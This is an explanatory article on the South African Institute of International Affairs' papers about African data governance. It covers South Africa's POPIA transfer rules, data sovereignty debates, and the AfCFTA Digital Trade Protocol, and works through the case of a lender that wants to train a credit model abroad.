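# The South African Institute of International Affairs on African data governance and cross-border data flows

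## SAIIA, its papers and the rules on moving data

The South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA) is a non-governmental think tank in Johannesburg, on the campus of the University of the Witwatersrand. Its stated aims are to contribute to public policy and encourage better-informed debate on international affairs, with an emphasis on Africa. Since 2020 it has published papers on the digital economy that bear on when data may leave the African country where it originated and who should decide. Some authors want African states to have more control over data, while others want common rules that let data move within the African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA), a trade agreement among African Union members. A third group of papers covers the e-commerce talks at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

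### Authors and funders

SAIIA's papers carry their authors' names, and many of those authors work elsewhere. According to the imprint of *Implementing the AfCFTA's Digital Trade Protocol* by John Stuart (2024), the views in the paper are the author's and "do not necessarily reflect the views of SAIIA". The phrase "SAIIA's position" is therefore misleading, at least on data. Some of the positions SAIIA has published conflict with each other.

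Alastair Tempest, who wrote the earliest of the papers, is chief executive of Ecommerce Forum Africa, an industry body. He previously ran a European federation of direct marketers. In *The Digital Economy and Ecommerce in Africa*, Tempest (2020) asked how online selling could increase trade between African countries. He later wrote *Digital Disruption in Africa* (2021) and *Why Regional Value Chains in Africa Need to go Digital* (2021) with Michelle Chivunga. She is chief executive of Global Policy House, according to the slides of their joint talk, *Mapping Innovations for the African Free Trade Area in Post COVID Times* (2020). SAIIA's author page *Alastair Tempest* also lists a paper on digital inclusion, published in November 2022 (SAIIA, 2022).

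Faith Tigere Pittet wrote about trade negotiations in *African Participation in WTO E-Commerce Negotiations* (2022) and *Designing AfCFTA E-Commerce Regulations for Africa's Development* (2023). Stuart is an economist and an associate of the Trade Law Centre (tralac). *SADC Futures of Digital Geopolitics* (2022), by Jan Hofmeyr, Ndeapo Wolf and Deon Cloete, is the main statement of the case for African control. SADC is the Southern African Development Community, a regional bloc. Hofmeyr heads research and policy at the Institute for Justice and Reconciliation in Cape Town. Wolf and Cloete work in SAIIA's Futures Programme, which Cloete leads. The paper's imprint has no disclaimer about authors' views, so it comes closest to an in-house view, though the missing disclaimer does not mean that SAIIA endorses it.

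Sweden's aid agency, Sida, supported the papers by Tempest and Stuart, both of which favour more open digital trade within Africa. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, supported the paper on sovereignty. Three papers are too few to show that a donor shaped the conclusions. Tempest's job creates a more obvious interest, because online sellers gain when customer data can cross borders cheaply.

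The chronology below lists the papers by the dates on their covers, alongside the legal changes most relevant to them, starting with South Africa's *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* (POPIA).

| Date | Paper or legal change |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | Tempest on e-commerce and the AfCFTA |
| July 2020 | POPIA's rule on transfers abroad takes effect |
| January 2021 | Chivunga and Tempest on digital innovation |
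| September 2021 | Chivunga and Tempest on regional value chains |
| February 2022 | African Union ministers endorse the AU Data Policy Framework, non-binding guidance for member states |
| June 2022 | Tigere Pittet on the WTO talks |
| October 2022 | Hofmeyr and colleagues on digital sovereignty |
| November 2022 | SAIIA paper on digital inclusion |
| July 2023 | Tigere Pittet on AfCFTA e-commerce rules |
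| February 2024 | The African Union adopts the AfCFTA's Digital Trade Protocol |
| December 2024 | Stuart on putting the protocol into practice |

### Three kinds of national rule

A cross-border data flow is the movement of data from a computer in one country to a computer in another. Data localisation is a legal requirement to store or process certain data inside the country. The two can coexist, since a law may require a local copy and still allow a second copy to go abroad. Data sovereignty is a state's authority over data generated in its territory. A state can pursue it through localisation, and also by setting conditions on data exports and giving a regulator the power to enforce them. Digital sovereignty is the broader power of a state or region to set the rules and choose the technology of its digital economy.

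National rules on transfers fall roughly into three groups. Under free transfer, a firm can send data abroad without permission or a legal test, although it may still be held responsible for what happens afterwards. Under conditional transfer, a firm may send data abroad if it meets the safeguards named in the law. Under compulsory local storage, certain data, or a copy of them, must stay in the country. The AU Data Policy Framework similarly divides transfers into open, conditional and limited, and gives China and Russia as examples of the limited kind.

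South Africa belongs mostly in the conditional group, with a small exception for tax records. According to *Data localization and regulation of non-personal data*, a guide by the law firm Baker McKenzie that is current to the end of 2024, a company needs written approval from the revenue service before it stores employees' tax information abroad. The guide also lists Reserve Bank rules on what banks must consider before they move data to a cloud service or offshore, but these rules do not require local storage.

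The kind of data also matters. Tempest complained, fairly, that people debating data flows lump together customers' personal data, business records such as orders and accounts, and government data, and look for one rule to cover them all. POPIA, for example, governs only personal information, so a mining company can send its drill readings out of South Africa without having to comply with it.

### POPIA's transfer rule

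Parliament passed POPIA in 2013, but most of it, including the transfer rule in section 72, took effect only on 1 July 2020. The Act aims to protect both the right to privacy and the free flow of information across borders. It gives most of the duties to the "responsible party", the body that decides why and how to process personal information. An "operator" processes the information on that body's behalf under a contract. The "data subject" is the person the information is about, and under South African law this can also be a company.

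Section 72 prohibits a responsible party in South Africa from transferring personal information to a third party in a foreign country unless one of five conditions is met.

- **Adequate protection.** A law, a binding agreement or a set of binding corporate rules (a corporate group's internal data policies) must bind the recipient to principles "substantially similar" to POPIA's own. It must also restrict onward transfers to further countries in much the same way as section 72 does.
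- **Consent.** The data subject agrees to the transfer. The Act defines consent as voluntary, specific and informed.
- **A contract with the data subject.** The transfer is necessary to perform that contract, or to take steps the data subject asked for before signing one. A travel agent who books a hotel abroad must send the guest's name.
- **A contract in the data subject's interest.** The transfer is necessary for a contract between the responsible party and someone else, concluded in the data subject's interest.
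- **Benefit without consent.** The transfer benefits the data subject, asking for consent is not reasonably practicable, and the data subject would probably have agreed.

Most routine transfers rely on the condition of adequate protection, which is also the hardest to apply. Coetzee (2024), in the peer-reviewed *Cross-Border Data Flows and the Protection of Personal Information Act*, points out that the Act gives no regulator or other body the power to declare a foreign country's law adequate. Firms in the European Union can look up the Commission's decisions on adequacy, but a South African exporter has to judge for itself, which in practice means paying for legal advice on each new destination. Commentators whom Coetzee cites fear that some firms will keep their data in South Africa instead, even though the Act does not generally require localisation.

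Data exporters usually rely on a contract when a foreign country's law may not protect the data adequately. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the use of standard contract clauses for transfers. It also held that exporters must still check the protection available in the destination country, because a contract does not bind that country's security agencies. Coetzee advises South African exporters to check for the same risk. No South African court had ruled on the issue when Coetzee's article appeared in November 2024.

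Coetzee also found gaps in the section's reach. It binds responsible parties but not operators, so a South African data processor that sends a client's records abroad seems to fall outside it. Only the contract with the client and the Act's general duties on operators then restrict the transfer. An email that passes through a foreign server is not a transfer, and an employee who opens the company's files while travelling is not a third party.

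Section 57 also requires a responsible party to get authorisation from the Information Regulator, which enforces POPIA, before sending "special personal information" or children's information to a third party in a country without adequate protection. Special personal information covers religious or philosophical beliefs, race or ethnic origin, trade union membership, political persuasion, health, sex life, biometrics and alleged offences. Coetzee takes the adequacy test to concern the country's level of protection. If that is right, an exporter whose contract satisfies section 72 could still need the regulator's permission.

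The regulator has four weeks to say whether it will investigate in detail, and a detailed investigation may last up to 13 weeks more. The exporter must wait for a decision but may presume approval if the regulator misses its deadlines. One authorisation covers repeated transfers of the same kind. No authorisation is needed in a sector where a code of conduct is in force.

### A lender and a foreign cloud

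Suppose a South African lender wants to use its repayment records on 200,000 borrowers to train a model that predicts who will default. It plans to upload the records to a cloud company's computers in another country, train the model there and use it to score new applicants in South Africa.

POPIA does not apply to data that nobody can trace back to a person, but the lender would probably have to do more than delete the names to qualify. The Act still covers the data if any reasonably foreseeable method could link it to other information that identifies the borrower. That may well be possible for a row with an employer, a suburb and the exact dates of 36 payments. Less detailed data would be safer but might make a worse model.

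If the records remain personal information, the lender is the responsible party and the cloud company is normally its operator. The lender must have a written contract with the company that covers security. A lawful transfer does not make the use of the records lawful, so the lender must also check whether training a model is compatible with the purpose for which it collected them, presumably to grant and manage loans. Under section 15 of South Africa's Act, this depends on factors such as how closely the two purposes are related and how the new use would affect the borrower.

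Most of section 72's conditions fit this case badly. The lender can perform its existing loan contracts without training anything abroad. Collecting consent from 200,000 people, many of whom repaid long ago, would be slow and incomplete. The lender might argue that better scoring benefits borrowers, but those the new model rejects would disagree. The remaining condition is adequate protection, which in practice means an agreement that holds the cloud company to principles like POPIA's and controls any copying of the data onward to another country.

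The lender may also need the regulator's permission. If the files contain fingerprints, facial scans or health details from a loan insurance form, they include special information, and the simplest course is to remove those fields before the upload. Section 57 requires authorisation when a firm uses identity numbers for a purpose other than the one intended at collection and aims to link its records to another organisation's. The lender would be doing this if it used the numbers to match its borrowers with a phone company's customers.

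Credit reporting also needs authorisation. The law firm DLA Piper (2021) reads this as covering credit bureaus that compile reports, not lenders. The Information Regulator's *Prior Authorisation* page refers more broadly to processing "for credit reporting purposes", so a lender that shares its scores with others would be wise to ask whether it needs authorisation.

The lender also has duties before and after the transfer. When it collects borrowers' information, it must take reasonable steps to tell them that it intends to send the information abroad and what level of protection the information will have there. Once the model is in use, section 71 restricts decisions about creditworthiness based solely on automated processing. If the model turns down an applicant, the lender must let them make representations and give them enough information about the model's logic to do so. The lender must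 therefore be able to explain the model, wherever it was trained.

Transfer rules matter for AI because training requires the data and the processors to be in the same place, or at least connected, and Stuart notes that Africa depends heavily on non-African cloud providers. Strict rules can leave a local firm with data it cannot afford to use, while loose ones can let the commercial value go abroad with the records. POPIA does little about that loss of value. It protects the borrowers' privacy but gives neither them nor the South African state a share in a model built from their records. The contract between the lender and the cloud company determines who owns the model.

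### What the SAIIA papers say about POPIA

Tempest says little about the Act. He names it in a footnote as a law signed in 2013 but "still not fully implemented", which was accurate at the time, a few weeks before section 72 took effect. His text describes South Africa's rules as applying to its citizens' personal and company data outside the country. This is right about companies but imprecise about citizens, because the Act applies according to where the responsible party is domiciled or where it uses equipment to process data, whatever the nationality of the person concerned.

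Tempest then proposed that the African Union consider a system like the EU's binding corporate rules for data flows across the continent. He treated these rules as equivalent to model contracts, whereas section 72 lists corporate rules and binding agreements separately and accepts both. South Africa had therefore already enacted a national version of his proposal, but it had, and still has, no assurance that other African states will recognise the same documents.

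The abstracts of the two 2021 papers name no national statute. In *Digital Disruption in Africa*, Chivunga and Tempest call for strong data protection and for harmonised rules that do not hinder the free flow of data, but do not say how a law like POPIA would have to change. Stuart asks governments to adopt common data protection standards and does not address POPIA's conditions either.

The paper by Hofmeyr and colleagues covers South African data law mainly through the Information Regulator, which enforces it. They interviewed the Regulator's Pansy Tlakula in July 2021, and they recommend more funding for data protection authorities, including the Regulator. They also judge that privacy law in the SADC region guards mainly against abuse by governments and is less strict with private companies. POPIA does not fit that description well, because it binds both public and private bodies and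 its broadest exemptions, for national security, criminal investigation and the Cabinet, favour the state.

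## The case for African control over data

In October 2022, Hofmeyr and colleagues worried that a region that buys its digital technology abroad and has few rules of its own will leave foreign companies and governments to decide how its economy and politics work online. Privacy law is a small part of their argument.

The authors begin with the economic argument that data is the raw material of the digital economy, which companies and states refine into knowledge they can sell or act on. Tlakula told them that data was "probably more important than oil". This popular comparison is misleading, because a country that exports a barrel of oil no longer has it, whereas a bank that copies its records to a data centre in Ireland keeps the originals. Raw data is also not scarce. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft National Policy on Data and Cloud* (2021), South Africa's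 first attempt at a policy on the subject, cites a 2012 estimate that people analyse and use only 0.5% of the world's data. The ability to process data is scarce, which supports the authors' expectation that the most powerful states will be those that build the digital economy's infrastructure.

### Three models of digital governance

The US, China and the EU are competing to supply that infrastructure or to write its rules, and Hofmeyr and colleagues argue that each one's approach reflects its values. US companies such as Google and Meta grew rich by collecting data on people's behaviour and using it to target advertising, and the US government stepped in only once the harm was visible. In China, the state steers the companies and can obtain their data at any time. The EU has no technology companies of comparable size, so it relies on regulation, above all the General Data Protection Regulation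 (GDPR), on which several other countries have modelled their own privacy laws.

China and the EU both call their approach digital sovereignty. The Chinese government means a state's right to shape its own digital domain without foreign interference, while the European version focuses on the rights of individuals. An African government that adopts the phrase has to choose between the two meanings.

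| | Approach | Role of government | Privacy law |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Open internet, with free flow of data across borders | Leaves innovation to private companies and regulates afterwards | Guards mainly against government; less strict with companies |
| China | State security comes before individual liberty | Directs innovation towards the state's priorities | Guards against companies but not against the state |
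| EU | Authorities must protect and expand individual liberties | Creates conditions for an industry with democratic values | Guards against both |
| SADC | Regional integration and digital sovereignty, for inclusive growth | Same wording as for the US | Same wording as for the US |

The paper describes the role of government and privacy law in SADC in exactly the words it uses for the US, without comment. This could be a finding that SADC states talk about sovereignty but govern like the US, but the rest of the paper suggests it is a shortcut. The paper says that many Southern African countries have only vague guarantees of privacy, which can leave more power with state bodies. It adds that this may explain why some governments are stalling on fuller laws, particularly where one party dominates. Privacy law in such countries can hardly be said to protect people mainly from government.

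### Dependence and bargaining power

Hofmeyr and colleagues warn that African states risk "digital colonialism" if they adopt foreign systems without rules of their own. By this they mean that the major technology powers would, intentionally or not, shape Africa's digital space in their own image and for their own benefit. They report that Huawei accounts for half of Africa's 3G networks and 70% of its 4G networks. US companies have responded with investments such as Google's Equiano undersea cable. Much of the influence works through technical standards, which market leaders usually write. These standards shape what the equipment can do, and latecomers buy what is available.

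This is a good account of how dependence arises, but it does not show that countries adopt a supplier's political values along with its equipment. The authors themselves see "limited evidence" that China wants to impose its model of governance on other countries. They cite a 2019 report by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, that names Zimbabwe as a key beneficiary of Chinese technology exports. A government that already wanted to watch its critics may well have found another supplier if China had not sold it the technology.

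Africa's bargaining power, in their view, comes from its market. They cite an estimate that 42% of the world's young people will be African by 2030, and technology companies want these young people as customers. Governments could use large infrastructure contracts to gain more influence in bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that sets technical standards for communications. They add that procurement would have to be transparent, or suppliers could sway the officials who award the contracts.

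Africa's market could give its governments bargaining power, but for now it gives them little. Only a third of Africans were using the internet when the paper came out. The authors also attribute the EU's influence to the size of its common market, which they say countries in the Global South can't match. A single SADC government has little to withhold from Google or Huawei, so governments have real bargaining power only if many of them negotiate together. Their need for finance weakens their position further. The authors suggest China's Digital Silk Road, its programme of digital investment abroad, as one way to pay for 5G networks, although this would deepen the dependence they warn about.

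### Recommendations and two warnings

Hofmeyr and colleagues want the African Union and the SADC secretariat to develop data sovereignty frameworks and bring national strategies into line with them. They ask for more money for regulators and for public systems with privacy built in from the start. They also want international organisations to help African states gain influence where technical standards are set.

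Regulatory sandboxes let firms test new data technologies under a regulator's supervision. In *Advancing Regional Regulatory Sandbox Cooperation for Data-Driven Growth in SADC*, Arnold (2026) found that sandboxes in SADC remained fragmented, with limited involvement from data protection authorities and little coordination across borders.

The most radical proposal is collective ownership of data, on the grounds that existing frameworks put individual and business interests first and that data could instead serve as a public good. The proposal does not specify who would hold the data for the public, who could sell access to it or how a person could object. A farmers' cooperative that pools its harvest records and a ministry that takes over everyone's phone records could both claim to practise collective ownership.

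The paper's first warning is that data sovereignty may "merely transfer the value" of personal data from international to local elites. If the South African lender trained its credit model on a local company's computers, more of the profit might stay in the country, but the lender's borrowers would be no better off.

Their second warning is that governments may use the tools of sovereignty to suppress dissent. Their examples are internet shutdowns, censorship and taxes on social media, and they expect more repression if economic conditions worsen. Their answer to both warnings is national regulation that protects rights. This is the weakest point in the case for control, because it relies on the same governments that the regulation has to restrain.

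### Surveillance in Johannesburg

The paper's main example of this danger comes from Michael Kwet's *The City Surveillance State* (2021), a SAIIA briefing based largely on interviews with officials in Johannesburg. The city's camera network began around 2003, when a business group installed 16 cameras to protect banks. The city took it over around 2008. By the time of Kwet's research, its control centre, which cost R71 million to build, had 512 cameras.

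Hikvision of China made the centre's basic cameras, IBM supplied recorders, and Canadian and German firms provided other parts. Huawei supplied facial recognition, which was still in a pilot phase. The centre was also testing a system from the South African state's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research that can combine data from cameras and other sensors. Vumacam, a private South African company, planned a network of more than 100,000 cameras, and the city was considering adding Vumacam's footage.

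Officials told Kwet that they envisaged using facial recognition to police undocumented people, and video analysis to police protests over poor public services. They admitted they had no studies showing that the cameras reduced crime.

Surveillance has spread since then. In 2023 the premier of Gauteng, the province that includes Johannesburg, announced cameras and drones for hostels, townships and informal settlements, according to Daily Maverick's *Joburg hostels and townships coming under surveillance by facial recognition cameras* (2023). Cape Town unveiled an aerial surveillance system in 2024, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Watching from above* (2025).

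The Johannesburg case supports the warning about governments better than the claim about foreign values. Chinese, North American and German equipment ran alongside a South African system, and South African officials considered using it against protesters. Stronger national control over data would not have stopped them. Hofmeyr and colleagues go beyond the evidence when they write, citing Kwet, that these technologies tend to profile poor and Black people. The passage in the briefing describes software that can detect skin tone and clothing, but not how the police have used it.

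Kwet proposes a much stronger remedy than the later paper does, calling for bans on CCTV surveillance by the state and companies, with residents deciding on any exceptions. Kwet has little faith in POPIA. Collen Weapond of the Information Regulator had given a preliminary opinion that people have "no reasonable expectation of privacy in public places", and that cameras may be lawful if they protect the safety of the people they film. The extra money that Hofmeyr and colleagues recommend for the regulator would not help much if the regulator reads the law this way.

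### What local storage can achieve

Many governments see compulsory local storage as the obvious route to sovereignty, though Hofmeyr and colleagues do not call for it. In *Digital Sovereignty in Africa*, Folashadé Soulé (2024) warns governments against confusing local storage with sovereignty. Soulé's main example is Senegal, which in 2021 moved government data from servers abroad to a data centre that Huawei had built with a Chinese loan. The head of the state's digital agency said the centre would "definitively resolve" the issue of digital sovereignty.

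A server's location does not by itself determine who can obtain the data on it. China requires its companies to provide access to data for national security reasons. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets the US government demand data from American companies wherever they store it. Soulé also mentions press reports from 2018 that data from the African Union's headquarters, which China had built, went to Shanghai every night.

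The economic evidence on localisation is thinner. Neither Hofmeyr and colleagues nor Soulé estimates its cost, and most of the available figures describe the market that a localisation rule would affect. Soulé cites a 2021 Nigerian newspaper report that 70% of the country's government agencies stored their data in overseas clouds, which gives some idea of how much would have to move. She also cites an estimate of about 700 new data centres in Africa over the next decade, but thinks power and connectivity problems will deter all but the largest investors. Kenya suspended a billion-dollar data centre in May 2026 because it would have used a third of the country's generating capacity, according to SAIIA's *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*.

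A large cloud company spreads the cost of buildings, electricity and engineers over customers in many countries. A rule that ties customers to one small market likely raises the cost per customer, and small firms are least able to absorb the increase.

The possible benefits are local investment, skills and faster services. Microsoft already had R20.4 billion of infrastructure in South Africa when it announced a further R5.4 billion, and Google put R2.5 billion into a cloud region in Johannesburg, according to the news site iAfrica. Both invested without a general localisation law in place, so investment does not require one. But South Africa is an unusually attractive market by African standards, so its experience does not show whether a poorer country could attract a data centre without such a law.

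Soulé still recommends localisation for sensitive government data such as electoral records. South Africa has moved towards a similarly limited rule.

### How South Africa narrowed its policy

The draft policy of April 2021 went a long way towards state ownership of data. Under its proposals, the country would have owned all data produced within its borders, even when the technology company involved was foreign. Anyone transferring citizens' data abroad would have had to keep a copy in the country for law enforcement. The state would also have co-owned data generated from natural resources and kept a copy. This rule might well have applied to a mining company's drill readings, which POPIA does not cover.

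The department also planned a state computing centre, with two backup replicas, to hold government data and offer cloud services to public bodies and South African businesses. The draft was inconsistent, because the same list of proposals left ownership of personal information to POPIA.

The rules on cross-border transfers in the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *National Policy on Data and Cloud* (2024) omit the claim to own all data generated in the country, the local copy for the police and the co-ownership of resource data. The final text requires local storage only for government data that concerns national security and sovereignty. How much data this covers will depend on how broadly officials interpret "sovereignty". For other data, the policy relies on compliance with South African law.

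Cost was a major reason. The department feared that state-built data centres could become "white elephants" and doubted that the government could compete with private employers for skilled staff. Under the final policy, the State Information Technology Agency buys data infrastructure and cloud services from industry instead. Any data centre the government uses should be available 99.995% of the time, a demanding standard in a country with an unreliable electricity supply, since it allows only about 26 minutes of downtime a year.

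Livia Dyer, a partner at DLA Piper, praised the final version as more "practical" than the draft, according to TechCentral, a South African technology news site. The department acknowledges a drawback to the change, which is that multinational companies dominate the country's cloud market. The policy calls for the Competition Commission to study that market for anti-competitive behaviour.

### Who owns the computers that run AI

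*AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), a University of Oxford study by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, measures this dependence for AI. It divides control over computing power into three questions: how much computing power is on a country's territory, which countries' companies own the data centres, and which countries' companies make the chips. The study covers nine cloud providers that together have about 70% of the world market.

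ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* cites a count of 132 cloud regions equipped for AI, in 33 countries. A cloud region is a location where a provider runs one or more data centres. US companies operate 87 of them, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. South Africa has four, and no other African country has any. iAfrica reports that American companies own three of the four and a Chinese company owns the other.

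These figures cover only public clouds, so they leave out machines such as South Africa's state-owned high-performance computing centre. They do show that location proves little about control. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) earlier used "Compute North" for countries whose public clouds are suitable for developing AI, and "Compute South" for countries whose public clouds are better suited to running finished models. Two of South Africa's four sites are designed for training, which would seem to put it in the Compute North, but no South African company owns either of them.

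SAIIA's web page on AI lists work on skills, employment and trade, and a publication on digital rights in SADC. The article that mentions the Kenyan data centre, published in mid-2026, deals directly with sovereignty. It opens with the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), which the government published in April 2026 and withdrew the same month because at least six of its 67 academic references were fabricated.

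The SAIIA article mainly argues that "authority follows ownership". African states can pass data protection laws and AI strategies, but the article calls their sovereignty "rented" as long as others own the data centres and chips. It proposes regional pooling of computing power, support for small open-source models and joint bargaining by the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa.

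This goes further than the 2022 paper, which also called for home-grown technology but argued that rules and market size could give Africa influence in the meantime. The article's conclusion that only owners gain the authority to write rules is too strong. European companies run six of the 132 cloud regions in the Oxford count, yet the EU wrote the privacy law that other countries copied, because foreign companies wanted access to its market.

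Researchers outside SAIIA also see infrastructure as the main obstacle. An analysis by the Institute for Security Studies (ISS), an African research organisation, holds that Africa's ambitions for AI governance will remain "aspirational" without massive investment in power, connectivity and computing. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examines products that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell to governments that want more control. The SAIIA article cites a Stanford survey, evidently this one, as finding that most such products only rearrange a country's dependence. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* says more cautiously that they "often" do so, and that they also offer ways to increase domestic control over computing and data.

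An African-owned data centre would still depend on foreign chips. Cassava Technologies, an African company, is building what it calls an AI factory with hardware from Nvidia, which also owns shares in Cassava. The SAIIA article accepts that Africa cannot match the largest cloud companies and advises governments to choose where sovereignty matters most.

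## The case for common African rules and freer data flows

A small online shop in Nairobi that starts selling to customers in Lagos and Accra may have to follow three different privacy laws. In 2020 Tempest described such differences as unintended barriers to trade. He argued that they burden small firms most, because a large company can pay for legal advice in every country where it sells. If the rules matched, the shop could reach many more customers at about the same legal cost.

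### From model contracts to common standards

The African Union had tried to align national laws through the Malabo Convention, its 2014 treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, but not every government followed it. Tempest wanted his proposed model contracts, which set standard terms for sending personal data abroad, to come under this convention. He also urged governments to resist trade partners who press for overly complex laws. By his account, though, all the African privacy laws then in place or in preparation followed European models, so they already contained much of that complexity.

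In their first 2021 paper, Chivunga and Tempest recommended promoting data sovereignty strongly but treating data localisation with care. They argued that a national server may be easier to attack than a large cloud, and that small states cannot afford their own infrastructure. Many African countries had no data centres, and some of South Africa's neighbours used its servers. Chivunga and Tempest therefore proposed common African rules on localisation.

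They define data sovereignty as legal ownership of data, based on where it is held, so a country would lose sovereignty over any record it let abroad. Their proposal makes more sense if sovereignty means authority rather than ownership. They suggest that a state can keep some of that authority by applying its privacy law outside its borders. On this view, a government can let data leave without giving up control, provided it can enforce its law against the recipient.

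In *Driving Digital Inclusion Within the AfCFTA Framework*, Chivunga and Tempest (2022) warned that localisation could make Africa less attractive for shared data centres, where many companies rent space, even though its supporters expect it to bring data centres. They also warned against rushing the AfCFTA's digital trade rules, because governments would not revisit them for some time and incomplete rules could widen inequality between countries.

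In December 2024 Stuart asked governments to align their laws with the new Digital Trade Protocol through common standards on data protection, cybersecurity and electronic transactions. He expected this to increase legal certainty and lower compliance costs. His proposal is more ambitious than Tempest's original one for a model contract, because it requires parliaments to change national laws.

None of these papers estimates what the differences between privacy laws cost. The 2021 paper's most striking forecast, a 52.3% rise in trade between African countries, comes from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, and concerns tariff cuts. Common data rules would probably help small exporters, but nobody at SAIIA has shown by how much.

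### How far apart national laws are

In 2022, 35 of Africa's 54 countries had data protection laws, according to Tigere Pittet. Another four had drafts and 15 had neither. Only 20 countries had laws in all four areas that UNCTAD tracks for e-commerce: data protection, electronic transactions, cybercrime and consumer protection. The number with data protection laws has probably grown, because Tanzania passed one later in 2022 and Ethiopia did so in 2024.

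Two countries can both have data protection laws and still block data transfers to each other. *Harmonisation of a regional legal framework for cross-border data transfers in Africa*, by two Kenyan lawyers, finds that African states regulate transfers differently. The most common test is whether the receiving country offers adequate protection, but each country may judge adequacy differently. South Africa leaves much of that judgment to the data exporter.

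The problem would remain even if every government chose the same one of the AU Data Policy Framework's three models. Vellum's *What will cross border transfers on the African continent look like* says the conditional model's safeguards can burden exporters and slow trade. If every state chose that model, the Nairobi shop would still have to prove its compliance separately in each country, unless regulators agreed to accept one another's proof.

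Abdulquadir (2026) examines the same problem as one of "legal interoperability" in *Cross-Border Data Flows and Digital Trade Integration in Africa*, a law thesis at Queen's University in Canada. Laws are interoperable if they work together without being identical. Tempest's model contracts would be one way to achieve this, and they look more attainable than matching statutes in 54 countries.

### What the Digital Trade Protocol requires

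The African Union's *Protocol to the Agreement Establishing the African Continental Free Trade Area* on digital trade would turn some of this guidance into binding law. Heads of state adopted it in Addis Ababa on 18 February 2024. Four of its articles matter most for data.

| Article | Rule | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (scope) | The Protocol applies to national measures that affect digital trade | It excludes government procurement and information that a state holds or processes, or that others hold or process for it |
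| 20 (transfers) | States must allow data transfers, including personal data, for digital trade by a "person of a State Party" | The annex on data transfers; exceptions for public policy and security |
| 21 (personal data) | Each state must have a legal framework that protects the personal data of people engaged in digital trade | States must take international principles into account but need not adopt a common text |
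| 22 (localisation) | A state may not make a person of another party use or locate computers in its territory as a condition of digital trade there | The same exceptions as for transfers |

Free transfer is therefore the default, but a government may restrict it to achieve a "legitimate public policy objective" or protect essential security interests. The measure must not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably, disguise a restriction on trade, or restrict transfers more than necessary. A government could probably limit transfers of patients' records to countries with sound privacy laws, but probably could not keep all sales records at home to win customers for a local data centre. Only states can bring disputes under the Protocol, so a company that objects to a rule would have to persuade a government to take up its case.

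Excluding government information removes one possible conflict with the case for African control. South Africa could still keep its national security data in the country, as its 2024 policy requires, and other states could follow Soulé's advice on electoral records. But South Africa's abandoned plan to require local copies of citizens' data for the police would have needed justification under Article 22, at least for companies from other parties.

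Article 21 falls well short of the common standards that Stuart wants. A state can satisfy it by passing a law quite unlike its neighbour's, and need only "endeavour" to set up a data protection authority. Article 19 requires mutual recognition of electronic signatures, invoices and digital identities, among other things, but does not mention data protection laws. The Protocol contains no model contract either.

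Much depends on the annex on data transfers. Kugler reported in *The AfCFTA Digital Protocol* in October 2024 that states were still negotiating it and seven other annexes. The African Union's heads of state adopted all eight on 16 February 2025, according to the law firm Oraro's *Unlocking Data*. Article 20 leaves the annex to list the legitimate policy objectives, specify how recipients may use data, and set limits on passing data to others. A one-line summary in ENA's *Africa is taking a giant leap in digital trade* describes the annex as ensuring privacy, security and "compliance with local laws". If that is accurate, exporters will still have to check national rules.

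### Transfers out of Africa

Article 20 does not specify a destination for data transfers. The duty to allow them depends on who is trading and for what purpose, so, read literally, it also covers transfers out of Africa. A Kenyan retailer with customers in South Africa could rely on the article to send those customers' orders to a data centre in Ireland.

A government could reply that the Protocol's aim is to promote digital trade within Africa and remove barriers among its parties. The literal reading is stronger, because the drafters said so when they wanted to limit a benefit to products from other parties, as in Article 6 on customs duties. But Article 20 is subject to the annex, so any limit on destinations in the annex would prevail. Even without such a limit, a state could use the exceptions to restrict transfers to countries with weak protection.

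Foreign-owned companies may also benefit, because the definition of a "person of a State Party" does not mention ownership. Such a person must belong to one party, do business in another and have substantial operations in a party's territory. The AfCFTA Secretariat's *AfCFTA Digital Trade Annexes* (2025) include separate rules for identifying "African-owned enterprises", but the annex on origin keeps the Protocol's wording for a person of a State Party. The Kenyan subsidiary of an American company might therefore qualify for free transfers.

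The SAIIA papers are most in tension on this point. Tempest's small exporter and a multinational's subsidiary would have the same right to move data, but the subsidiary is better placed to use it. Freer flows would enlarge the market, but they would not determine who profits from it or spread computing evenly. In the Oxford count, South Africa has the only African cloud regions equipped for AI, so data from elsewhere on the continent would probably go there or overseas.

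### What would change for the lender

Little would change for the South African lender if it lends only at home. It would not be a "person of a State Party", because the definition requires doing business in another party's territory, and POPIA would still govern its upload to a foreign cloud.

Suppose instead that the lender offers loans online in Ghana, both countries have ratified the Protocol, and the lender wants to score Ghanaian applicants on computers in Johannesburg. Ghana would have to allow the transfer or justify restricting it, and would need a similar justification to require a local server. A transfer of old repayment records to train a new model is less certain to qualify, because the transfer must be "for the conduct of digital trade" and the annex may restrict how the lender uses the data.

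South Africa could probably defend POPIA's transfer rule as a privacy measure. It might struggle to defend applying the rule to corporate borrowers' records, since POPIA protects companies' information and the Protocol defines personal data as information about natural persons. The lender's safest course would be to keep its existing contracts with cloud providers and use the Protocol to argue against new obstacles.

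### Stuart's order of reforms

Stuart thinks governments can change regulations faster than they can build infrastructure, and build infrastructure faster than they can teach skills. He also recommends aligning regional rules with the Protocol in phases, as the AfCFTA does with tariffs. In the short term, governments would align their rules on cross-border data flows, electronic contracts, invoicing and authentication. Rules on personal data protection, digital identities, payments and logistics would follow in the medium term, because these areas are more complex and involve more people.

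The second stage comes too late for personal data. If a country opens transfers before it protects the data it receives, its neighbours have good reason to use the exceptions to block transfers to it. Otherwise, their citizens' records could end up in a country where nobody can enforce their privacy rights. Stuart himself lists data protection laws among the "foundational" measures for a digital economy, which suggests they should come first. He is right that such laws take time, so the free movement of personal data will take time too.

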